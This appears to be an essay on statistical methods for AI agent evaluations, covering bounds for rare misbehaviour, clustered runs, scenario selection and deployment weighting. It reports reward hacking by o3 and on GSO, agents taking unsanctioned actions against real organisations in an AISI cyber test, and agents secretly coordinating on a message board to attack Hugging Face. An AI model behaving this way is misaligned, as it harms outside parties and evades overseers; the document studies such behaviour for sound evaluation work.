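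An evaluator who already plans to repeat a task can examine some of these factors without extra runs. For example, the evaluator could split 48 runs into 12 for each combination of two harnesses and two operating systems, which gives 24 runs per harness and 24 per operating system. This is enough to detect only a very large difference, of around 40 percentage points, and only on that task, but 48 runs of one configuration can't detect any difference between harnesses or operating systems.

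## Small tests for rare unwanted behaviour

Most of the experiments so far counted successes, which are common enough to give a usable average. Safety evaluators often look for rare, unwanted behaviour, such as an agent deleting files unrelated to its task or attacking a computer it had no permission to access. A small test for such behaviour usually finds few events or none.

### What zero events show

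Suppose an agent misbehaves with probability *π* in each run of one configuration. The chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *π*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *π* grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of *π* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *π*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *π* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this bound for small medical trials in which no patient has the side effect being studied. For 60 runs without the unwanted behaviour, the bound is 4.9%.

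Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *π*) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *π*) is close to −*π* when *π* is small, the bound simplifies to about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which gives 5% for 60 runs. It has a long history in drug safety, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature first discussed it in 1975.

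An evaluator can also use the formula to plan a test. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 clean runs, and lowering it to one in 1,000 takes 2,995. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If researchers add a protective treatment and none of seven patients loses any hearing, they can be 90% confident that the rate is below 31%. But the 90% bound for seven patients is 28%, so the treatment might barely help. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from limited data that a treatment is harmless. An agent that misbehaves in one run in 100 still has a 55% chance of completing 60 runs without misbehaving.

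The bound isn't an estimate of the rate either. Drug regulators use the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects reported only after a drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. If none of the 300 patients in a trial had the side effect, the rule gives "up to one in 100", even if the true rate is one in 100,000.

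A count of zero means only that no events were detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If a monitor catches only half of an agent's misbehaviour, the upper bound on the true rate after 60 runs without an alert is 9.7%, compared with 4.9% if it catches all of it.

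Observing a few events leaves the rate nearly as uncertain as observing none. One event in 60 runs of a configuration gives an estimated rate of 1.7%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.04% to 8.9%. Three events give an estimate of 5%, with an interval from 1% to 14%.

### Sixty clean runs in three designs

All these bounds apply to one configuration. To make a claim about other configurations, the evaluator can count how many tested configurations showed the behaviour at least once. If none of *N* randomly drawn configurations shows it, the same formula with *N* in place of *n* bounds the share of configurations that would show it in the same number of runs. The table compares three ways to allocate 60 runs when none shows the behaviour.

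| Configurations × runs | Upper bound on the rate in any one configuration tested | Upper bound on the share of configurations in which the behaviour would have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 60 | 4.9% | 95% |
| 6 × 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 60 × 1 | 95% | 4.9% |

The 95% in the top row means that even if 19 out of 20 configurations would show the behaviour within 60 runs, the evaluator could still have drawn one that wouldn't. More runs of that configuration would lower the 4.9% but not the 95%. To bring the last column down to 5%, the evaluator needs 59 configurations, however many runs each gets.

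The last column also gives an upper bound on the population rate. A configuration that misbehaves in a share *p* of its runs has at least probability *p* of showing the behaviour in any set of runs, so the average rate can't exceed the share of configurations in which the behaviour would appear. As with the earlier interval for a single configuration, extra runs can't tighten this bound without further assumptions, because the behaviour might occur in every run of some configurations and never in the others.

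Assuming that every configuration has the same rate of misbehaviour, all three designs would give an upper bound of 4.9% on that rate. This assumption is hard to defend because misbehaviour often depends on some feature of the situation, such as a password left in a file or a task with no legitimate solution. Suppose 5% of configurations have such a feature, and the agent misbehaves in half of its runs in those configurations and never in the others. Sixty configurations with one run each would reveal the misbehaviour 78% of the time, compared with 26% for six configurations with ten runs each and 5% for one configuration with 60 runs.

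### When one task supplies the events

The same clustering affects tests that do find unwanted behaviour. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks ten times each and cheats in ten of the 200 runs. The pooled rate is 5%, with a Wilson interval from 3% to 9%. If all ten cases come from one task, it is more accurate to report that the agent cheated every time on that task and was not caught cheating in the 190 runs of the other 19. One task in 20 gives an exact interval from 0.1% to 25% for the share of tasks on which the agent would cheat.

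Rates this extreme do occur on single tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had observed that OpenAI's model o3 often engages in reward hacking on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the task's designers didn't intend. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a one-week project that repeated one of the tasks, in which the agent has to speed up a training program. A judge model found reward hacking in all ten runs. Clearer instructions didn't help, but adding an instruction with more information about the model's situation reduced the count to three in ten.

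Given ten out of ten, the zero-event formula puts the cheating rate in the original configuration at 74% or more. The drop to three in ten is too large to plausibly be chance (p = 0.003, exact test). But an evaluator who had started with the second set of instructions would have reported 30% for the same model on the same task. Neither figure measures how often o3 cheats on other tasks.

*Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* instead counts hacks across different problems. Its hack rate is the number of hacked problems divided by the number of problems in GSO, a benchmark in which agents make existing software run faster. On average, about 30% of a model's solutions were hacks. This happens to match the three in ten from the single task, but it is much better evidence of how often models cheat on a kind of work, because each problem gave the model a new opportunity to cheat.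 GSO covers only optimisation problems, though, which may offer more opportunities to cheat than ordinary bug fixes.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped a cybersecurity evaluation after its security team noticed unusual network traffic. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the tested configurations differed from the public versions.

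In the 122 runs, AISI describes seven models attempting a single challenge on two simulated networks, an existing one and a new one. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog post based on AISI's technical report, describes the networks as two versions of the same one. The runs therefore provide one independent unit of evidence about how agents behave in other cybersecurity challenges, or at most two if the networks are counted separately.

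The events were also concentrated in one model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

Without Mythos 5, the pooled rate falls from 8% to 1%, or one run in 79. The 8% depends on how many runs AISI gave each model and is not the rate for any single model. The other five models showed none of the behaviour in 44 runs, but this is weak evidence that they are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, because their combined rate could still be as high as 6.6%.

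The ten runs were also not independent of each other. AISI writes that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. One agent also left accounts and other material in public, which later agents found and used. Chaos Labs reports that this agent was Mythos 5, in a separate run from the main one, and that GPT-5.6 Sol later used the access it had left. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions might not have happened without Mythos 5, and the one run in 35 doesn't measure GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour alone.

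A Wilson interval for Mythos 5's nine runs in 43 goes from 11% to 35%, but it assumes that the runs were independent, which they were not. AISI could get a better count from the logs by including only the runs in which an agent began to misbehave before it had found anything left by another agent, or by treating every run with access to the shared material as one group. The result would be between one and ten events, and AISI's description of "a few connected behaviours" suggests the lower part of that range.

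In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, though some agents broke them even with correct instructions. Runs with and without the error are different configurations, so they need separate rates of rule-breaking.

### Seven hundred agents on one message board

The count is harder to interpret for an incident earlier the same month, when agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

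The formula for independent runs would put a margin of only 3 points on the 58% figure (700 out of 1,200), but these agents were not independent, because they read the same messages and worked on joint projects. One agent set up the main board, and another sent about a tenth of the assignments on it during its active periods. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work traceable to that coordinator. If the coordinator had steered the group elsewhere, the count might have been close to zero instead of 700.

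The incident is one event for the claim that a large group of communicating agents will attack an outside company. A second independent event would require another group that started with an empty board. The count can be different for other claims. For example, agents opened a channel of communication at least twice, because they set up a separate, less important board about five hours before the main one. METR's account doesn't establish that the second opening was independent of the first.

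The rate of unwanted behaviour depends on which agents are counted. METR's analysis covers only agents that used the board at some point, so the 58% applies to agents that had already found it. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then at most 3.5% of the agents launched joined the attack. Neither percentage is the chance that a single isolated agent would have attacked Hugging Face, because these agents had help. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had also usually received an impossible task by mistake.

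To measure how often agents join such an attack, an experimenter could show the same saved board to many fresh agents, each in its own copy of the environment. Their decisions would be independent, and a few dozen would give a usable rate. That rate would be specific to that board, including its coordinator and plan.

### Scenarios kept because they produced the behaviour

Evaluators often look for a rare behaviour by trying many scenarios and keeping those in which it appears. This is an efficient way to find problems, but the rate in the kept scenarios does not estimate the rate across all the scenarios tried.

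Suppose an evaluator writes 100 scenarios. In 90 of them the agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, and in the other ten it misbehaves in half, so the average rate is 5.9%. The evaluator runs each scenario once and keeps those that produced misbehaviour. On average this leaves about six scenarios, five of them from the group of ten. The runs used to select them all contain the behaviour, so counting only those runs would give a rate of 100%. Fresh runs of the kept scenarios would give about 43%, which is a correct estimate for those scenarios but about seven times the average for the original 100. Even the 5.9% reflects what the evaluator chose to write rather than what users ask for.

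Rewording one scenario until it produces the behaviour has the same effect. If each of 20 versions has a 5% chance of producing the behaviour in a single run, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Readers need to know about the other versions to interpret the published one. A report should give the number of scenarios and wordings tried, the rule for keeping them, and a rate based only on runs made after choosing which to keep.

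Scenarios selected because a model misbehaved in them work well for testing a remedy. For example, the added instruction reduced o3's reward hacking from ten runs in ten to three in ten. Such scenarios are less fair for comparing models. If an evaluator finds scenarios by testing one model and then runs a second model on them, the first will tend to look worse even if both misbehave equally often overall, because the evaluator never searched for scenarios in which the second misbehaves. Searching with both models and pooling the scenarios removes most of this bias.

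Published incidents are selected in a similar way, since an organisation has no incident to report when its agents stay within bounds. The reports from AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 are closer to independent units than the agents within any one report, because they came from separate organisations. They aren't fully independent, since Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each appeared in more than one organisation's tests. Chaos Labs adds that the causes differed, as some evaluators had deliberately allowed internet access, while in the Hugging Face case the agents found a route nobody had intended. Nobody has published the number of comparable evaluations in which nothing happened, so the reports can't be turned into a rate. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, which could supply part of the denominator of that rate.

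### What a single case can prove

One example is enough to show that an agent can do something, no matter how many tasks the evaluator ran or how they chose them. Someone who reports one striking case can therefore fairly reply that they never claimed a rate. AISI takes this position, saying it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts, only that it was "possible, sustained, and new".

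A single case can also be enough reason to act. AISI decided to restrict internet access and monitor evaluations as they run, without first estimating how often agents would misbehave elsewhere. These precautions are a small burden compared with the harm from a successful attack, so they make sense over a wide range of possible rates of misbehaviour. The rate matters much more when the precaution would itself be a large loss, such as withdrawing a useful agent.

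Someone has to read the transcript and check what the agent did to confirm that the one case is real. A judge model that wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs has a 45% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 60 harmless runs. AISI combined automated scanning with expert review of its runs. METR had so many long transcripts that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. A mistake by one of those agents could slightly change the count of 700, but it couldn't cast doubt on whether the attack happened.

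Once an evaluator has verified a case, they should repeat the same configuration to find out whether it was a fluke. The count should exclude the run that revealed the behaviour, because that run is why the evaluator chose the configuration. If the behaviour returns in most of ten fresh runs, it is a regular feature of that configuration, and other researchers can study it. If 20 fresh runs are all clean, the rate could still be as high as 14%, so the evaluator can call the behaviour uncommon in that configuration but can't dismiss the original case as a one-off.

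## From a test rate to a rate in real use

An agent that misbehaves in half of its test runs of one scenario may rarely misbehave in real use if users almost never encounter that scenario. To estimate the rate in real use from test results, an evaluator also needs to know how often users encounter each kind of situation.

### Rates and weights

Let *p*ₖ be the agent's rate in configurations of kind *k*, and let *w*ₖ be the share of real use that belongs to that kind. The shares add up to 1, and

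rate in use = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of small bugs and 10% of changes that span several services. If 80% of requests are small bugs, its overall rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. If only 20% are small bugs, the same agent's rate is 26%. NIST's generalized accuracy is also a weighted sum, but its weights come from how the benchmark's developers chose its questions.

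A study of one configuration gives one rate but not the weights needed to calculate an overall rate. Even if the evaluator learns from elsewhere that bugs of this kind make up 2% of requests, a success rate of exactly 40% on them adds only 0.8 percentage points to the overall success rate. The other 98% of requests could add anything from 0 to 98 points. The same arithmetic applies to unwanted behaviour. If a scenario comes up in one task in 1,000 and the agent misbehaves in half of those tasks, it adds one bad run per 2,000 tasks.

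Users influence the weights by choosing which tasks to give the agent. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Princeton University researchers, 2026) contrasts an agent that always fails on the same tasks with an equally accurate one that fails on different tasks each time. Users of the first agent can learn which tasks to keep for themselves. In the example above, shifting the mix from 50/50 to 80/20 would raise the success rate from 50% to 74% without changing the model.

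The weights also depend on what the claim counts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests, proposed changes that a project can review and merge, from 224 organisations. Pull requests with detected AI use typically had a lower review rate, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. Both results can be right. Suppose nine people each open ten pull requests and get 80% of them reviewed, while a tenth person opens 110 and gets 30% reviewed. The review rate is then 52.5% per pull request, which describes the code that enters the project, and 75% per contributor, which describes the average contributor's practice.

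### Local tasks and hidden tasks

Nguyen built the small coding agent discussed earlier for a competition that runs each entry on hidden GitHub issues. The public score is the share solved out of 58 of them. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* lists the scores of four entries for which Nguyen also had many local results:

| Agent | Local success rate | Hosted score |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, public reference agent | 37 of 70 tasks (53%) | 0.18 |
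| Larger model, agent in two parts | 38 of 70 tasks (54%) | 0.12 |
| Small model, unmodified agent | 20% of runs | 0.06 |
| Small model, third candidate | 23% of runs | 0.05 |

The hosted scores are 22% to 34% of the local rates. Run-to-run noise can't explain the drop. Ten public submissions of the reference agent solved between 8 and 11 of the 58 tasks, or 14% to 19%, so its score of 18% was not unusually low. The choice of tasks is also an unlikely explanation if both sets came from the same population. The reference agent's two rates differ by 35 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is about 8 points if tasks are independent.

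The hidden tasks must therefore be harder for these agents, or the conditions must differ. Nguyen points out that the 70 development tasks are public and that the small agent's local tasks were limited to those that had loaded and passed validation. The hidden tasks may not resemble either set. The competition also limits a scoring run to 12 hours, so a slow agent can run out of time before finishing the last tasks. Nguyen didn't test which explanation is right, and concludes that local counts are useful for comparing agents on the same tasks but don't predict a hosted score.

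Multiplying a local rate by a typical ratio wouldn't solve the problem. With ratios from 0.22 to 0.34, a local rate of 0.50 would correspond to a hosted score from 0.11 to 0.17. The ratios also come from only one competition.

The order of the agents is also uncertain. In both pairs, the agent with the better local result had the lower hosted score, but each score comes from a single submission. For the larger model, the gap of 0.06 is about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the difference between two submissions of identical files. Nguyen calculates that detecting a true gain of two tasks in 58 would take about ten submissions of each agent, or 20 days at the permitted rate of one submission per day.

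### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

Hidden tests grade both competition entries and local runs, but in real projects a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, often decides whether to accept a change. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much this difference matters. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks, without being told who or what wrote them. The patches covered 95 issues from three of the benchmark's 12 repositories.

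The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 points lower when graded by maintainers than by the automated tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Some rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others were merely verbose or ignored the project's standards.

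METR calculated a standard error of 2.7 points for the 24.2-point gap by resampling patches, which leaves out several sources of uncertainty. The 68% comes from only 47 patches and has a 95% interval from 54% to 80%, which by itself would move the gap between roughly 15 and 30 points. The sample is only three repositories for a claim about other projects, and four people for a claim about other maintainers. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the study can't distinguish a strict reviewer from a strict project there. The gap did appear in all three repositories, including 18.3 points in scikit-learn and 23.3 in Sphinx, which is some evidence that it isn't specific to one of them.

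METR also compared the models' automated scores on the 95 issues with their scores on all 500 and found them close. This suggests these issues are about as hard as the rest, but it can't show whether maintainers of the other nine repositories would be equally strict.

The gap may be a different size for agents in real use. In the test, the models had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR says the result doesn't show a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

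### Errors that more configurations can't remove

The difference between a population's test rate and the rate in use can be split into two parts. Let *v*ₖ be the share of kind *k* in the test population, and let *q*ₖ be the agent's rate on that kind in real use, with real graders, users and oversight. Then

test rate − rate in use = Σ(*v*ₖ − *w*ₖ)*p*ₖ + Σ*w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)

The first sum is the effect of a different mix of tasks, and the second is the effect of different conditions. A real evaluation also has sampling error, because it observes only some configurations from the test population. Sampling more configurations reduces this error but does not change either sum.

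The two sums can also cancel. Suppose half of a test's tasks are small bugs, and the agent has the rates from the first example, so it scores 50%. In use, 80% of requests are small bugs, but a maintainer accepts only 60% of the agent's fixes for those and 5% of its larger changes. The rate in use is 49%. The test score is close to this only because the test's harder mix of tasks lowered it by 24 points while lenient grading raised it by 25. If users began to send more large changes, the rate in use would fall and the two would no longer agree.

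Users can raise or lower an agent's success rate. They may describe a bug badly, but they can also answer the agent's questions or ask it to try again. Oversight also determines which mistakes count. The Princeton researchers recommend that evaluators say whether a claim is about an agent working with a person or alone, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent working with a person but too low for one working alone.

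A merged pull request may not have been reviewed. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied pull requests that coding agents had opened in public GitHub repositories. Of those that were merged, more than half were merged within six minutes. Agents' pull requests were about three times as likely as people's to be merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment (9.6% against 2.9%). A high merge rate in such data is therefore weak evidence that maintainers would approve the code after reading it.

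### Who or what deployment studies count

Studies of agents in use have huge numbers of records but far fewer independent units. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company that had set out to double its merged pull requests per engineer with AI. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools, and clustered the standard errors by developer. Their main estimate is that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level at the usage reached in April 2026. For a claim about other companies, the study has only one independent unit, the company itself. The researchers describe it as unusually favourable to AI and treat its results as an upper bound on what an average company would see.

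*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) compares engineers in one Microsoft organisation with themselves over 43 weeks. It estimates that engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest use than in weeks without the tool, for the same measured effort. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) also compares Microsoft engineers with themselves, and clusters its standard errors by engineer. Although the two studies cover different tools, they count as evidence from only one company.

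Russo instead treats repositories as the units. Russo found an ICC of 0.39 for the log of the time agents' pull requests took to be merged or closed, after adjusting for the pull request, the agent and the repository's visible features. By the earlier formula, the 25,841 pull requests behind this figure are equivalent to at most about 1,000 independent ones for estimating an average over repositories. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories, and limits the number of human pull requests from each repository so that no project dominates.

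| Study | Records | Independent units for a broader claim |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 196,212 pull requests | 564 developers in the main analysis, 1 company |
| Heilman and colleagues | 43 weeks of work | 16,223 engineers, 1 company |
| Russo | 25,841 agent pull requests | 392 repositories |
| *Not All Agents Are Equal* | 13,777 pull requests | 810 repositories |

Comparing agents with such data is difficult because people choose which agent to use where. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates a merge probability of 84.3% for Claude and 73.5% for Codex after statistical adjustment. It also reports that Cursor tends to appear in more popular repositories than the other agents. In Russo's data, 285 of the 392 repositories had pull requests from only one agent, so a pooled comparison can't fully separate the effect of the agent from the effect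 of the project. The other 107 allow a fairer comparison between agents within the same project.

None of these studies measures the share of requests that an agent completes correctly. Output per developer also depends on how much people use the tool, and a request the agent failed may never become a pull request. The records are more useful for estimating the weights, such as the proportions of bug fixes and new features, than for estimating success rates.

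### Sampling frames and strata

A sampling frame is the list from which an evaluator draws tasks. For a company, it could be every request that its developers gave a coding agent in the past three months. A random sample from this list has, on average, the same mix of tasks as the full list, and the evaluator can state exactly which population the result describes. The sample cannot include requests that are missing from the list, such as those that developers never made because they expected the agent to fail.

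Public data have gaps of this kind. AIDev, the collection that Russo used, contains 930,292 agent pull requests, but the detailed part covers 33,596 of them (3.6%), all from repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. A random sample of any size from that part would provide little evidence about private company code.

Stratified sampling divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws separately from each. If *n*ₖ is the number of independent tasks from stratum *k* and *s*ₖ² is the variance of their results, then

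variance of the weighted average = Σ*w*ₖ²*s*ₖ² / *n*ₖ

The table applies this to the agent from the first example, with 100 tasks from 100 different repositories, each run once, and a true mix of 80% small bugs.

| How the evaluator draws 100 tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|
| At random from all requests | 4.4 points |
| 80 small bugs and 20 large changes | 3.0 points |
| 50 of each, reweighted | 3.5 points |
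| 5 small bugs and 95 large changes, reweighted | 10.8 points |

Drawing 50 of each gives a slightly less precise estimate for this mix than drawing 80 and 20, but it is safer if the mix may change. If the same results were reweighted to 20% small bugs, the standard error would again be 3.5 points.

For a claim about many repositories, the evaluator should sort the repositories into strata and then draw several from each. Age is one reasonable basis. A study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated increase was only 12% and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The evaluator needs at least two repositories per stratum to estimate how much repositories within a stratum differ.

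### The limits of reweighting

An evaluator who already has results from a badly balanced set of tasks can reweight them, as in the last row of the table. This corrects the mix, but there is still too little evidence because the five small bugs get 80% of the weight. Reweighting also works for scenarios that someone kept because they produced unwanted behaviour, if the evaluator knows how often such scenarios occur and uses only fresh runs.

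Reweighting can't account for a kind of task that nobody sampled, because there are no results to weight. If the agent succeeds on 80% of the sampled kinds and these make up 70% of use, its overall rate is between 56% and 86%. Narrowing that range requires either testing tasks of the missing kind or making an assumption about them.

The missing tasks can also be hard to recognise. In August 2025 METR began a new experiment on how AI affects the speed of experienced open-source developers, after an earlier one found that they took about 20% longer with AI. METR (2026) calls the new data an unreliable guide to the current effect, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. According to Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, 30% to 50% of the developers also reported holding back some tasks to avoid having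 to do them without AI. These may well be the tasks on which AI helps most. Two tasks can have the same label and expected length but differ in how much AI helps, so reweighting by label or length would not correct the bias.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to account for the missing tasks and developers by assigning them assumed speedups. This gives an overall speedup of about 20%, but the author deliberately chose values on the high side and doesn't offer the figure as a best guess. The calculation is useful for showing how much the missing data could matter.

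### Measuring again as use changes

Both the rates and the weights go out of date. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as written by AI rose from almost none to about 90% in 28 months. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. So a merge late in the study had often passed a different kind of check from an early one.

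An agent's overall success rate can fall even when it improves at every kind of task. Suppose a new model raises success on small bugs from 90% to 95% and on large changes from 10% to 20%. Users respond by sending more large changes, and the mix of small bugs to large changes moves from 80/20 to 60/40. The overall success rate in real use then drops from 74% to 65%.

An evaluator could distinguish such changes by rerunning one set of tasks with every new model and drawing a fresh set from recent requests each quarter. The repeated set shows how rates change between models on the same tasks, and the fresh set reflects what users currently ask for. The repeated set will gradually become less trustworthy if developers tune their agents on it.

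A team that works in one repository can avoid much of the weighting problem by testing the agent there. Russo proposes a fixed-length trial in which the team compares how quickly the agent's pull requests are merged or closed with how quickly its human members' pull requests are. Russo hypothesizes that this comparison would predict later reverts, rework and abandoned changes better than the agent's benchmark score does. The idea is plausible given how much repositories differ in Russo's data, but it is untested. Testing it would require following many repositories from the trial to the later outcomes and counting each repository as one unit.
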